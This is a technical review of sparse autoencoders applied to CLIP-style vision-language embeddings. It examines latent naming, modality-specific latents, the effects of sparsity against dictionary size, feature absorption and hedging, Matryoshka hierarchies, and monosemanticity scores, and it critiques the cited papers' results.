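In the reverse-weighted Matryoshka SAE with 6,144 latents, 140 latents (2.3%) passed all three tests, and the number varies with the sparsity setting. The accepted latents include "smile", "heart" and "trio", which fires on groups of three. The word "6" was among the rejected candidates. Its best latent had a similarity of 0.40, and that latent's top captions included ones about a 60th anniversary and a building numbered 63, but also a 75th anniversary and a blues concert.

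The paper is unclear about what the second check compares. Its description refers to a latent's two best words. If the check compares those words, "smile" could have passed with its similarity of 0.59 only if "smiles" and "smiling" both scored below 0.3 or were missing from the vocabulary. But for "6", the paper gives the similarities of the word's two best latents, 0.40 and 0.17. Comparing latents makes more sense with a vocabulary full of near-duplicates.

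However, it would also reject good latents. If one latent responds to arch bridges and another to suspension bridges, both will be close to "bridge", and neither is likely to be twice as close as the other. Failing the checks is therefore weak evidence that a latent is uninterpretable.

### Why the 0.42 threshold doesn't carry over

The SAE subtracts $b_{\text{pre}}$ from every embedding it encodes. When Zaigrajew and colleagues also subtracted it from the word embeddings before comparing them with the decoder, the best similarities averaged about 0.1 and peaked between 0.15 and 0.2, so no name would have passed the 0.42 threshold. Without the subtraction, correct matches scored above 0.42, but more than 95% of words had the same best latent either way.

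The formula for the similarity after subtraction explains how this can happen. With t for the word's embedding and a decoder direction of length 1, it is

$$\cos(d_j,\, t - b_{\text{pre}}) = \frac{d_j \cdot t \;-\; d_j \cdot b_{\text{pre}}}{\|t - b_{\text{pre}}\|}$$

For a given word, the denominator is the same for every latent. If $b_{\text{pre}}$ is nearly perpendicular to the decoder directions, the second term in the numerator is close to zero, so subtracting $b_{\text{pre}}$ divides all the similarities by about the same amount.

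Suppose t has length 1, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ has length 2.3 and is perpendicular to t and to the decoder directions. The denominator is then $\sqrt{1 + 2.3^2}$, or about 2.5, so two latents with similarities of 0.50 and 0.20 drop to 0.20 and 0.08. The first is still 2.5 times as similar as the second, so it passes the ratio check with or without the subtraction, but it passes the 0.42 threshold only without it.

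Zaigrajew and colleagues decided not to subtract $b_{\text{pre}}$, because the names of latents that scored about 0.2 with the subtraction looked right when they checked them by hand. The 0.42 threshold therefore applies to their preprocessing, and anyone who centres the embeddings differently needs a new one, which they could choose by checking names by hand at several similarity levels. The 95% agreement covers only the best latent for each word. The best word for each latent could change more, because the denominator differs from word to word.

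### The modality gap

Papadimitriou and colleagues compared average similarities in CLIP and SigLIP and found that two images, or two texts, are closer to each other than an image is to a text. This modality gap might seem to rule out naming image directions with words, but the comparison is between one word and another. Let m be the average text embedding:

$$d_j \cdot t = d_j \cdot m + d_j \cdot (t - m)$$

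The first term is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect which word is chosen when all the text embeddings have the same length. Naming works as long as the differences between words align with the differences between images. A latent can therefore get a good name from text even if it never fires on text.

### Running an image SAE on captions

To test transfer to text, Zaigrajew and colleagues ran SAEs trained only on images on captions from CC3M. The table gives their results for ViT-L/14 and 6,144 latents, with the shares of zeros converted to counts.

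| SAE trained on images | FVU on images | FVU on captions | Active latents, images | Active latents, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 64 | 0.172 | 0.760 | about 307 | about 1,750 |
| TopK, k = 256 | 0.011 | 0.366 | about 614 | about 1,330 |
| L1, λ = 0.03 | 0.185 | 0.427 | about 490 | about 610 |
| Matryoshka, reverse weights | 0.007 | 0.060 | about 1,050 | about 1,080 |
| Matryoshka, uniform weights | 0.002 | 0.026 | about 1,550 | about 1,510 |

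With k = 64, the TopK SAE recovers 24% of the variance among captions, while the reverse-weighted Matryoshka SAE recovers 94%. Results are similar for ViT-B/16, where the fraction of variance unexplained on captions is 0.733 for the TopK SAE and 0.044 for the Matryoshka SAE.

The TopK SAE also preserves little of the similarity between captions. Zaigrajew and colleagues measure this with CKNNA, a score that is high when inputs with similar embeddings also have similar activations. The score falls from 0.762 on images to 0.025 on captions for the TopK SAE with k = 64, but only from 0.809 to 0.775 for the reverse-weighted Matryoshka SAE.

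The comparison is probably unfair to the TopK SAE, because the TopK rule seems to have been off for captions too, and captions activate nearly six times as many latents as images do. With the rule on, the TopK SAE's error on captions might be much lower. The L1 SAE, which has no such rule, has about the same error as the TopK SAE on images and a much lower error on captions.

The Matryoshka result is also less impressive than it looks, because an SAE with more than 1,000 active latents for 768 dimensions can reconstruct captions well even if its latents mean nothing on text. To find out whether meanings transfer, we have to look at which captions activate each latent. The "smile" latent passes this test, since its top captions include "person with a lovely smile" and "man smiling to the camera". But Zaigrajew and colleagues chose it from the 140 latents that had already passed the checks.

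Zaigrajew and colleagues centred the image and text embeddings separately, so the gap between the two averages can't explain the errors on captions. The two sets of embeddings must also vary in different ways around their averages.

### Training on captions instead

Zaigrajew and colleagues also trained Matryoshka SAEs on captions and concluded that these generalise better to images than image-trained SAEs do to captions. Only half of their comparison is usable, because for the reverse-weighted SAE trained on text, the table gives identical values for captions and images on all four measures, including the standard deviations. One set is probably a copy of the other, and we can't tell which is the original.

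The uniform-weighted pair doesn't have this problem:

| Uniform-weighted Matryoshka SAE | FVU on captions | FVU on images | Active latents, captions | Active latents, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on images | 0.026 | 0.002 | about 1,510 | about 1,550 |
| Trained on captions | 0.001 | 0.015 | about 1,280 | about 1,230 |

The caption-trained SAE has a lower error on unfamiliar input (0.015 compared with 0.026) and uses fewer latents. This supports the conclusion, but the evidence comes from only one pair of runs.

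### Latents that fire on only one kind of input

One might expect an SAE trained on images and captions together to learn latents that respond to both. To test this, Papadimitriou and colleagues define a modality score for each latent:

$$\text{modality score}_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_j]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_j] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}[z_j]}$$

A latent scores 1 if it fires only on images, 0 if it fires only on text, and 0.5 if its average activation is the same on both. In CLIP and three similar models, most latents scored close to 0 or 1. Weighting latents by their average activation made the pattern stronger.

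Papadimitriou and colleagues tested the explanation that these latents simply encode whether the input is an image or a text. They used each decoder direction as a classifier and measured how well an embedding's position along it separates images from text. An accuracy of 50% means that the direction is perpendicular to the difference between the two groups. The strongest latents often separated the groups well, but many others, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, came close to 50%.

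A latent can fire on only images or only captions even if its decoder direction is neutral between them, because the encoder determines when it fires. Suppose the first number of an embedding measures how much "dog" it contains, and the second is +1 for images and −1 for captions. Take a latent with decoder direction (1, 0), encoder row (1, 1) and encoder bias −1. A photograph of a dog at (2, 1) scores 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the latent fires. A caption about a dog at (2, −1) scores 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so it doesn't. In a TopK SAE, a latent can also fail to fire on captions because enough other latents score higher.

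The SAE then needs a second latent for dogs in captions, with a similar decoder direction. Papadimitriou and colleagues look for such pairs with a bridge score:

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\big] \times (d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The average runs over matching pairs of images and captions. The score is high when latent i fires on an image, latent j fires on its caption, and the two latents have similar directions. For example, an image latent for surfboards connects to a group of caption latents with related meanings. The score doesn't correct for how active each latent is overall, so two latents that fire strongly on almost everything can also score highly if their directions are similar.

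Qin and colleagues cite these one-sided latents as a reason to build sparsity into CLIP itself. Their sparse CLIP applies the loss that matches images to captions directly to the sparse outputs.

### Training latents to respond to both

Dhimoïla and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and altered the SAE's training. They assume that a concept shared by images and text should have the same average squared activation in both. Their alignment term, described earlier, encourages this by rewarding the SAE for giving an image and its caption similar codes. The table compares SAEs trained with and without the term, at a target L0 of 20.

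| Measure | ViT-B/32, without | ViT-B/32, with | ViT-L/14, without | ViT-L/14, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 85.9% | 83.7% | 79.3% | 78.7% |
| Image–text alignment due to shared latents, relative to one-sided latents | 0.33 | 4.23 | 1.57 | 4.09 |
| Change in retrieval recall after removing one-sided latents | 0.224 | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.021 |

With the term, shared latents account for about four times as much of the match between images and captions as one-sided latents do, with little loss of explained variance. This ratio rises more than tenfold only in ViT-B/32. In the other five models, it rises between 1.6 and 3.9 times, although Dhimoïla and colleagues write that the increase is more than tenfold across models.

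The claim that one-sided latents can be removed without harming retrieval fits ViT-L/14 well, but for ViT-B/32 the removal still changes recall by 0.125. The tests used SAE reconstructions, so these results don't include any harm from information the SAE had already lost.

Papadimitriou and colleagues describe CLIP as connecting images with text through pairs of one-sided latents, while Dhimoïla and colleagues attribute the connection to shared latents. SAEs of both kinds reconstruct the embeddings about equally well, so the one-sidedness must come at least partly from how the SAE was trained, and we can't take it as a fact about CLIP.

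The same caution applies to the shared latents, because the alignment term rewards the SAE for finding them. In experiments on artificial data, the term didn't create shared latents when the data had none, which is some reassurance. With real embeddings, the result depends on the term's weight. Dhimoïla and colleagues warn that too small a weight has no effect and too large a weight can produce degenerate features.

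## Does stricter sparsity make features more generic?

Daujotas reported in 2024 that stricter sparsity makes features more generic. With fewer active latents per image, the SAEs seemed to learn general latents for a subject, such as cats, and lose the details. Daujotas judged this by looking at pictures. The closest measurement on CLIP's final embedding suggests the opposite, since the latents of sparser SAEs fired on images that were more alike. Both findings can be right, because a latent may respond to a narrow set of images and still miss the differences between them.

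### What the claim rests on

The claim comes from Daujotas's post about the SAE with 81,920 latents, about 60 of which are active on an average image. Many images had several active latents for what looked like the same thing, such as cats or patterns. Daujotas argued that each of these latents encoded a different nuance of the subject, so they weren't redundant. Sparser SAEs used fewer and more generic latents for each subject and had a higher reconstruction error, which made it harder to analyse a subject in full visual detail.

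The higher error is unsurprising, but the claim about generic latents needs more support. It seems to be based on the generated pictures that Daujotas used to choose between SAEs. Daujotas gives the sparsity (L0) only for the chosen SAE, and doesn't report whether the others had the same dictionary size or how many latents were generic or specific.

### Three breeds of cat

An example with three cat breeds shows why the size of the dictionary matters. Let $g$ be a direction for what all cats have in common, and let $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ be directions for what is peculiar to each breed. All four have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The embedding of breed i is

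$$x_i = 3g + n_i$$

so its squared length is 10, and any two breeds have a cosine similarity of 0.9. The three breeds are equally common, and the SAE's biases are zero.

| Latents available for cats | Active per image | A solution with the lowest error | Squared length lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | One general cat latent | 6.7% |
| 3 | 1 | One latent for each breed | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | One general cat latent and three for the nuances | 0 |

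With a single latent, the best direction is that of the average cat embedding, $3g + (n_1 + n_2 + n_3)/3$. It recovers 9.33 of each embedding's squared length of 10, and the missing 0.67 is the part that distinguishes the breeds. With three latents, each can point along one breed's embedding, so nothing is lost. Both SAEs use one active latent per image, so only the dictionary's size explains why one has a generic latent and the other has three specific ones.

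If we instead fix the dictionary at four latents, stricter sparsity has the opposite effect to the one Daujotas described. With two active latents, the SAE can combine a general cat latent with one for a nuance. With only one active latent, it has to learn a separate latent for each breed to avoid error, and the general cat latent disappears.

Daujotas's observation could still hold for real photographs, which vary in many ways at once. If cats come in 20 breeds, 20 poses and 20 settings, an SAE with four active latents per image needs 61 latents, one for cats and 20 for each kind of variation. With one active latent, it needs 8,000, one for every combination. If it has only a few hundred latents for cats, each has to cover many combinations, and its direction will be close to their average. Stricter sparsity would then produce more generic latents, but only because the dictionary is too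 small for the number of combinations.

### Sparser SAEs fire on more similar images

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained Matryoshka SAEs on ImageNet at four sparsity levels. The input was the final embedding of a ViT-L/14 that takes slightly larger pictures than usual (336 pixels wide). They gave each latent a monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate it look alike:

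$$\mathrm{MS}_j = \frac{\sum_{a \neq b} \tilde{z}_{aj}\,\tilde{z}_{bj}\,s_{ab}}{\sum_{a \neq b} \tilde{z}_{aj}\,\tilde{z}_{bj}}$$

Here $\tilde{z}_{aj}$ is latent j's activation on image a, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $s_{ab}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images a and b in DINOv2, a separate image network. The published formula divides by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight. A latent that fires on 1% of images could then score at most 0.0001, so the reported scores are presumably weighted averages, as the paper describes them. When people chose which of two latents had the more uniform top images, they usually agreed with the score, especially when the two scores were far apart.

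| Target number of active latents | Explained variance | Average score | Share of images on which an average latent fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 | 0.12% |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 | 1.3% |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 | 2.6% |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 | 6.5% |

The last column assumes a dictionary of 768 latents because the row for 20 active latents matches the paper's other results for that size. The paper's caption, however, gives an expansion factor of 16, which would mean 12,288 latents.

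The average score falls from 0.37 to 0.07 as the limit loosens, so stricter sparsity makes the latents narrower by this measure. This is partly because the average share of images on which a latent fires equals L0 divided by the number of latents. With the same dictionary, a lower L0 therefore means that the average latent fires on fewer images. At one active latent per image, the SAE roughly sorts the images into 768 groups, so the average group is only a little larger than one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

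That SAE also explains only 31% of the variance. The reconstructions of all the images in a group lie along the same line, so they lose whatever distinguishes two photographs of the same breed. This may be what Daujotas saw, since a picture generated from such a latent would show an average member of the group and look generic, even if the latent fires on a single breed.

The score doesn't measure nuance directly either. A latent for long fur might fire on cats, dogs and rugs. It would get a low score because the images differ, even though long fur is the kind of detail Daujotas wanted the SAE to separate out.

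Pach and colleagues also varied the size of the dictionary while keeping 20 active latents. The average score rose from 0.16 with 768 latents to 0.23 with 3,072, then fell to 0.13 with 49,152. Explained variance rose throughout, from 66.8% to 78.2%. In the largest dictionary, an average latent fires on only about 23 of 50,000 images, so latents that fire rarely do not necessarily fire on similar images. Some of the extra latents may encode small remainders with no clear subject. But the number of latents above any given score kept growing, so the larger dictionaries added specific latents as well as unclear ones.

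Pach and colleagues' results give little support to Daujotas's view that similar latents aren't redundant. They compared the top 16 images of every pair of latents in a dictionary of 12,288 and found that only about 16,000 of 75 million pairs shared an image. They took this as evidence that the latents are distinct, but two random sets of 16 from ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would overlap about as often. With so many images available, two latents for the same subject could easily have different top images by chance.

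### What the counts of one-word names show

Zaigrajew and colleagues counted how many latents passed their naming checks at different sparsity levels. The table gives the counts for SAEs with 6,144 latents. "Close to a word" means the latent passed the similarity threshold and was matched with its best word, whether or not it passed the ratio check.

| SAE | Close to a word | Passed all checks | Passed all, as a share of those close to a word |
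|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 32 | 1,021 | 216 | 21% |
| TopK, k = 64 | 873 | 238 | 27% |
| TopK, k = 128 | 455 | 211 | 46% |
| TopK, k = 256 | 168 | 134 | 80% |
| Matryoshka, reverse weights | 237 | 140 | 59% |
| Matryoshka, uniform weights | 195 | 125 | 64% |
| L1, λ = 0.03 | 874 | 97 | 11% |
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 217 | 29 | 13% |
| L1, λ = 0.001 | 77 | 8 | 10% |

Within the TopK and L1 families, sparser SAEs generally have more validly named latents, although k = 64 has slightly more than k = 32. Zaigrajew and colleagues see this as support for the idea that sparsity makes latents specialise. But the number of active latents can't be the only cause, because the reverse-weighted Matryoshka SAE has more valid names than the strictest L1 SAE (140 versus 97) even though it has more than twice as many active latents per image (about 1,050 versus 490).

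A match with one word also doesn't show whether a latent is generic. "Mammal", "cat" and "siamese" are all single words, and a latent that closely matched any of them would count the same. The counts are better evidence that a latent is clean, meaning that its direction lies close to one word and no other latent matches that word nearly as well. Measuring how general the latents are would require placing their names in a hierarchy of concepts, which the paper doesn't do.

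The ratio check may even favour generic latents, because it seems to reject a latent when another is almost as similar to the same word. If the word "cat" points along $g$ in the example above, each of the three breed latents has a similarity of 0.95 to it, so all three fail. In the dictionary with a general cat latent, that latent has a similarity of 1 and the nuances have 0, so it passes. An SAE that learned separate breeds would therefore get fewer valid names than one that learned cats in general.

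The TopK counts fit this explanation. At k = 32, six times as many latents are close to a word as at k = 256, but only 21% of them pass all the checks, compared with 80% at k = 256. The sparser SAEs may have several latents near the same word, which would mean they divide subjects up instead of merging them. The L1 SAEs fit less well, since at every penalty about nine in ten of their candidates fail.

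Larger dictionaries don't produce more valid names. With k = 64, the number of valid names is 238 for 6,144 latents, 232 for 12,288 and 238 for 24,576. The extra latents may still capture finer distinctions, since many of those have no single-word name.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also examined activations above 15 on ImageNet's validation images. In the sparser TopK SAEs, few of these came from latents with valid names: 6 of 113 at k = 32, 0 of 18 at k = 64 and 0 of 3 at k = 128. The share was higher at k = 256 (8 of 12) and in the two Matryoshka SAEs (8 of 21 and 7 of 22). The researchers suggest that strong sparsity creates composite features, in which one latent stands for several concepts.

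These counts are too small to support strong conclusions. Only about 4% of all latents have valid names at k = 32 and k = 64, so 6 of 113 is slightly more than expected by chance, and 0 of 18 is unsurprising. Only the high shares at k = 256 and in the Matryoshka SAEs stand out.

A simpler cause of large activations is that fewer latents reconstruct each embedding. The embeddings have an average length of about 27.7, and the contributions of the active latents must sum to a vector of roughly that length. If 32 perpendicular latents contribute equally, each must have an activation of about 4.9, compared with 1.7 for 256 latents. A higher activation in a sparser SAE is therefore not by itself evidence that the latent combines several concepts.

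### Splitting and absorption

Research on language models has found two ways in which an SAE divides up a general feature. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call the less harmful one **feature splitting**, in which one latent in a small SAE becomes several in a larger one. For example, "mathematics" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". In an SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2, they found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a small l. Both latents are easy to recognise, and whether two are more useful than one depends on the purpose.

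**Feature absorption** is harder to notice. The same team found a latent that seemed to fire on words starting with S but did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. Anyone who looked only at the first latent's top examples would conclude that it fired on every word starting with S.

The sparsity rule causes this. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can either activate two latents for it or put both meanings into one. Using one latent gives the same reconstruction with a sparser code. To confirm the cause, Chanin and colleagues trained an L1 SAE on artificial data with four known features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with a second, more general feature, the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever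 both were present.

The cat example has the same structure. A general cat latent plus a nuance latent needs activations of 3 and 1, for an L1 penalty of 4λ. A breed latent needs a single activation of $\sqrt{10}$, for a penalty of about 3.16λ. Both reconstruct the embedding exactly, so training favours the breed latent. A TopK rule also favours it, because using one latent for the cat leaves another free for the rest of the picture. The autoencoder might then learn a "cat" latent that fires on most cats but not on Siamese ones.

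In language models, Chanin and colleagues found more splitting in sparser SAEs, and more absorption in SAEs that were both sparser and larger. Latents from SAEs with a low L0 tended to be precise but incomplete. When one fired, the word usually started with the right letter, but the latent failed to fire on many other words starting with that letter. Latents from SAEs with a high L0 tended to be less precise but more complete. These results are consistent with Pach and colleagues' scores on CLIP, and they don't support the idea that sparser latents are more generic. But first letters are much simpler than the visual nuances of a photograph.

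### Mixing features that occur together

Too few active latents can also make an SAE mix two features when neither is a more general version of the other. Suppose cats and sofas have perpendicular directions of length 1, half of all cat photographs also show a sofa, and the SAE can use only one latent per image. With a pure cat latent, the squared error is 0 for a cat alone and 1 for a cat on a sofa, an average of 0.5. If the latent's direction tilts 10 degrees towards "sofa", the errors become 0.03 and 0.66, an average of 0.34. Training therefore favours a cat latent that includes some of the sofa direction.

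Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found this effect in artificial data whose true features they knew. In one test, an average of two features were active at a time, and they trained an SAE with an L0 of 1.8, starting from the correct solution. When one feature tended to occur with four others, the latents for those four all acquired a positive component of it. The component was negative when the feature tended to occur without them.

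A larger test had 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with the correct L0 of 11 recovered them. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but at an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features together. The SAE with an L0 of 5 still reconstructed the data better than the true features did at the same L0, with an error of 2.73 compared with 4.88. The wrong dictionary would therefore have looked better on a plot of reconstruction against sparsity.

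This gives a different explanation for what Daujotas saw. A latent that mixes cats with sofas and living rooms would produce a picture of a typical cat scene, which could easily be mistaken for a generic cat. The mixing would also fit the composite features that Zaigrajew and colleagues suspected, though neither study tested for it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a test that needs no labels, based on the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. Mixed latents contain parts of the same features, so their directions overlap more. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0. In two language models, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, the value at which the latents worked best as classifiers.

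Some of the curves were flat over a wide range of L0, so the test is better at ruling out values that are much too low than at finding the best one. The figure of 200 also can't be transferred to CLIP, because embeddings of whole images may contain a different number of features.

The decoder similarities that Zaigrajew and colleagues report for CLIP seem to be averages of signed rather than absolute cosines, so positive and negative values cancel. They are all between 0.001 and 0.004, whereas random directions in 768 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.029. These figures therefore can't show whether the latents overlap more at k = 32 than at k = 256. Anyone with the trained SAEs could compute the average absolute cosine in minutes.

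A dictionary that is too small has a similar effect, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls **hedging**. In the three-breed example, the best direction for the single cat latent is the average cat, which includes a third of each nuance, rather than $g$. If most of the cats in the training set were Siamese, the "general" latent would lean towards Siamese cats.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, their directions should move as the new latents take over the features mixed into them. On Gemma 2, the old latents moved much more in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, though they still moved somewhat even with 65,536. Changing L0 between about 5 and 200 had only a minor effect. This is one of the few direct comparisons of dictionary size and sparsity,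 and it supports the idea that a small dictionary blurs features more than strict sparsity does, at least through hedging in a language model.

### Can one SAE learn both coarse and fine features?

Matryoshka SAEs aim to learn general and specific features together. In the cat example, the two designs lead to different dictionaries.

Pach and colleagues nest the dictionary, so the first block of latents has to reconstruct the embedding without the others. If that block has one latent for cats, its best direction is that of the average cat, and it has to fire on every cat to keep the first block's error low. The later latents then only have to add what distinguishes each breed. This prevents absorption, because a breed latent in a later block can't replace the general one in the first block's reconstruction.

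Zaigrajew and colleagues instead nest the number of active latents, expecting small budgets to capture coarse concepts and larger ones to add detail. But with four latents for cats and budgets of one and two, separate breed latents give no error at either budget, while a general latent plus nuances loses 10% of the squared length at a budget of one. The training loss therefore favours the breed latents, so such a hierarchy need not contain a general cat latent if the dictionary has room for the breeds.

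They tested for a hierarchy with what they call progressive recovery. For each image, they sorted the activations by size and reconstructed the embedding from the largest one, then from more and more of them. For SAEs trained with k = 32 or k = 64, reconstruction stopped improving soon after k activations. The Matryoshka SAEs kept improving, although with the fewest activations they were slightly worse than the SAE trained with k = 32.

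The test shows that the code can be cut off at many points and still be useful, but not that the largest activations stand for coarse concepts. Principal component analysis, which describes data by its directions of greatest variation, would also improve steadily as components are added, whether or not anyone could recognise those components.

Pach and colleagues' taxonomy test comes closer to measuring meaning. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with 1,536 latents on images from iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of organisms labelled by species. The nested blocks contained 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 latents, to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each latent, they took the 16 images that activated it most and found the depth of the lowest taxonomic group that each pair shared. A depth of 1 means the pair shares only a kingdom, and a depth of 5 means it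 shares a family.

| Level of the SAE | Intended match | Depth if the match were exact | Average depth found | Average monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 latents | Kingdom | 1 | 3.33 | 0.06 |
| Up to 16 | Phylum | 2 | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| Up to 69 | Class | 3 | 3.85 | 0.09 |
| Up to 359 | Order | 4 | 3.86 | 0.16 |
| Up to 1,536 | Family | 5 | 4.06 | 0.24 |

Pach and colleagues conclude that the SAE's hierarchy can be aligned with the human one. Later levels are more specific on average, and the monosemanticity score rises at every step. But the depth falls between the first two levels, and it spans 0.73 steps of the taxonomy across all levels instead of four. The first three latents should each cover something like a kingdom, yet their top images typically share a class, such as birds or mammals.

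The method may account for some of this. A latent that fires on all animals could still have 16 birds as its top images, so images drawn from its whole range of activations would be a better test. The first average also comes from only three latents. The paper reports no SAE trained without nesting, so it is unclear how much of the pattern is due to the Matryoshka training.

Even where a general latent does emerge, it may mix in other features. The first blocks of a Matryoshka SAE are in effect very small SAEs, and Chanin and colleagues found that this makes them hedge more, combining several features in one latent. Matryoshka training therefore reduces absorption but increases mixing. Giving the levels different weights in the loss can improve the balance, but it did not eliminate either problem in their experiments.

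### An experiment to separate sparsity from dictionary size

Finding out whether sparsity or dictionary size makes features generic would require varying the two independently on the same CLIP embeddings. One reasonable design is to train TopK SAEs with k = 16, 64 and 256 at each of three dictionary sizes, such as 1,536, 6,144 and 24,576 latents, using three random starts for each combination. The auxiliary loss should keep most latents alive, because otherwise stricter sparsity would also reduce the number of working latents and the two settings would no longer be independent.

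ImageNet's dogs would make a good test subject, because they supply more than 100 labelled breeds. For every latent that fires mainly on dogs, one would count the breeds that activate it, using all of its activations and not only the strongest. One would also train a classifier to tell the breeds apart from the latent activations, to check how much detail the code keeps. The competing explanations make different predictions:

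- **Sparsity makes latents generic.** At every dictionary size, a lower k means that each latent covers more breeds, and the classifier gets worse.
- **The dictionary is too small.** Latents cover many breeds in the smallest dictionary and few in the largest, and k matters much less once there are enough latents.
- **Sparsity splits features.** At a fixed dictionary size, a lower k means that each latent covers fewer breeds. The general dog latent disappears or stops firing on some breeds.

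Counting the breeds that activate a latent would not detect mixing, because a latent that combines one breed with its usual surroundings would still look specific. Testing the latent on photographs of the same dogs against unusual backgrounds would reveal the mixing, because its activation would drop.

An easier experiment could test Daujotas's observation directly by generating pictures from only the 15 largest activations for each image in the existing SAE, which has about 60 active latents, and comparing them with pictures from an SAE trained to use 15. If both sets looked equally generic, using fewer latents per image would be enough to explain the loss of detail, without assuming that the sparser SAE had learned more generic latents.

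## Do the features mean what they seem to mean, and would another run find them?

Many latents seem to have a recognisable meaning. A reviewer approved 63% of the labels that a language model wrote for one CLIP SAE's latents, and people usually agree with an automatic score of how alike a latent's images are. But both checks rely on the images that activate a latent most, and a latent can respond more weakly to quite different images. Some latents may also be specific to one training run. When researchers repeated the training on SigLIP2, a model similar to CLIP, the most used latents reappeared each time, but the rarely used ones mostly did not.

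### Labels written by a language model

For *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas used Google's language model Gemini to label the latents of the June 2024 SAE. Gemini received some of the images that most activated each latent, plus a standard template picture with and without the latent turned up. The template pictures helped when the other images alone were ambiguous. A human reviewer rated 63% of a random sample of 200 labels as good or great.

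With 200 labels, the sampling error is about 7 percentage points either way. The lack of a baseline, such as ratings of labels for the embedding's raw coordinates, is a larger problem. A reviewer can also approve a label that is too broad, such as "outdoor scene", which fits many sets of photographs. Daujotas suggested a stricter test, which has a language model use the label to predict which images will activate the latent and then counts the false positives. The test would also need to count the images that activate the latent but don't fit the label.

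Gemini sometimes mislabels latents that have a clear meaning. It labelled one latent "Harmful stereotypes", but a commenter found that the latent seemed to respond to casual photos of trans women in nice dresses. The share of latents with a clear meaning could therefore be higher than 63%.

However, this SAE probably has more than 10,000 latents active on each image. Gemini received only the strongest examples for each latent, so even a good label may not describe most of the images on which the latent fires.

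### A score that needs no labels

Pach and colleagues' monosemanticity score does not use labels. It is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly the latent fires on both. The conference version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* divides by the total weight, which confirms that the reported scores are weighted averages.

Comparing every pair is slow, since 50,000 images make 1.25 billion pairs. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, showed that one pass through the images gives exactly the same score:

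$$\mathrm{MS}_j = \frac{\big\|\sum_a \tilde{z}_{aj}\,h_a\big\|^2 - \sum_a \tilde{z}_{aj}^2}{\big(\sum_a \tilde{z}_{aj}\big)^2 - \sum_a \tilde{z}_{aj}^2}$$

As before, $\tilde{z}_{aj}$ is the rescaled activation of latent j on image a, and $h_a$ is the embedding of image a in the network used to measure similarity, scaled to length 1. Squaring the weighted sum of embeddings produces all the pairwise products at once. It also pairs each image with itself, and the subtracted terms remove these self-pairs. For 50,000 images, the new formula cut the computing time from 18.8 minutes to 0.9 seconds.

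Many weak activations can give a latent a low score even when its strongest activations are all on similar images. Suppose a latent fires at full strength on 20 photographs of polar bears, which have a similarity of 0.8 to each other. It also fires at a tenth of that strength on 200 unrelated photographs, which have a similarity of 0 to each other and to the bears. The 190 pairs of bear photographs have a total weight of 190, and the other 23,900 pairs have a total weight of 599. The score is therefore 190 × 0.8 / 789, or about 0.19.

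### Do people agree with the score?

Pach and colleagues put 1,000 questions to 71 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each question showed two grids, each containing the 16 ImageNet training images with the highest activations for one latent or raw coordinate. The workers chose the grid that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing", and the majority of three answers decided each question.

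The majority picked the one with the higher score in 82.8% of cases. Agreement rose from 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

The 82.8% agreement depends on the mix of questions, which Pach and colleagues balanced across small and large differences in score. Most differences within a single SAE are small. In their Matryoshka SAE with 3,072 latents, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.19, so two random latents would typically differ by about 0.2. Agreement in the preprint is 71% for differences between 0.2 and 0.3. The score therefore separates very clear latents from very unclear ones well, but is much less reliable for ranking similar ones.

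The workers also saw only the images that activated each latent most strongly. In the polar bear example, they would see 16 bears and probably judge the latent very clear, although its score is only 0.19. The study therefore can't show whether the score weights weak activations correctly. It also doesn't test names for the latents, since nobody had to say what the images had in common.

### Are the latents clearer than CLIP's own neurons?

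Pach and colleagues report that SAE latents score much higher than the raw coordinates of CLIP's final embedding, which they call neurons. The coordinates average 0.0135, while the latents of two SAEs with no more latents than the embedding has coordinates average 0.12 (BatchTopK) and 0.16 (Matryoshka). About 90% of the Matryoshka latents score higher than the coordinates do. Pach and colleagues conclude that sparsity itself separates concepts, even without a larger dictionary.

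However, the score may be unable to detect a raw coordinate with a clear meaning. The 768 coordinates all have almost the same score, with a standard deviation of 0.0002. This is probably because the score rescales each unit's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. An SAE latent is at zero on most images, so those images drop out of the average. A raw coordinate takes both positive and negative values, so a typical image ends up near 0.5. A pair of its strongest images then has only about four times the weight of a typical pair, and there are far more typical pairs. The score is therefore close to the average similarity of any two images, regardless of what the strongest images show.

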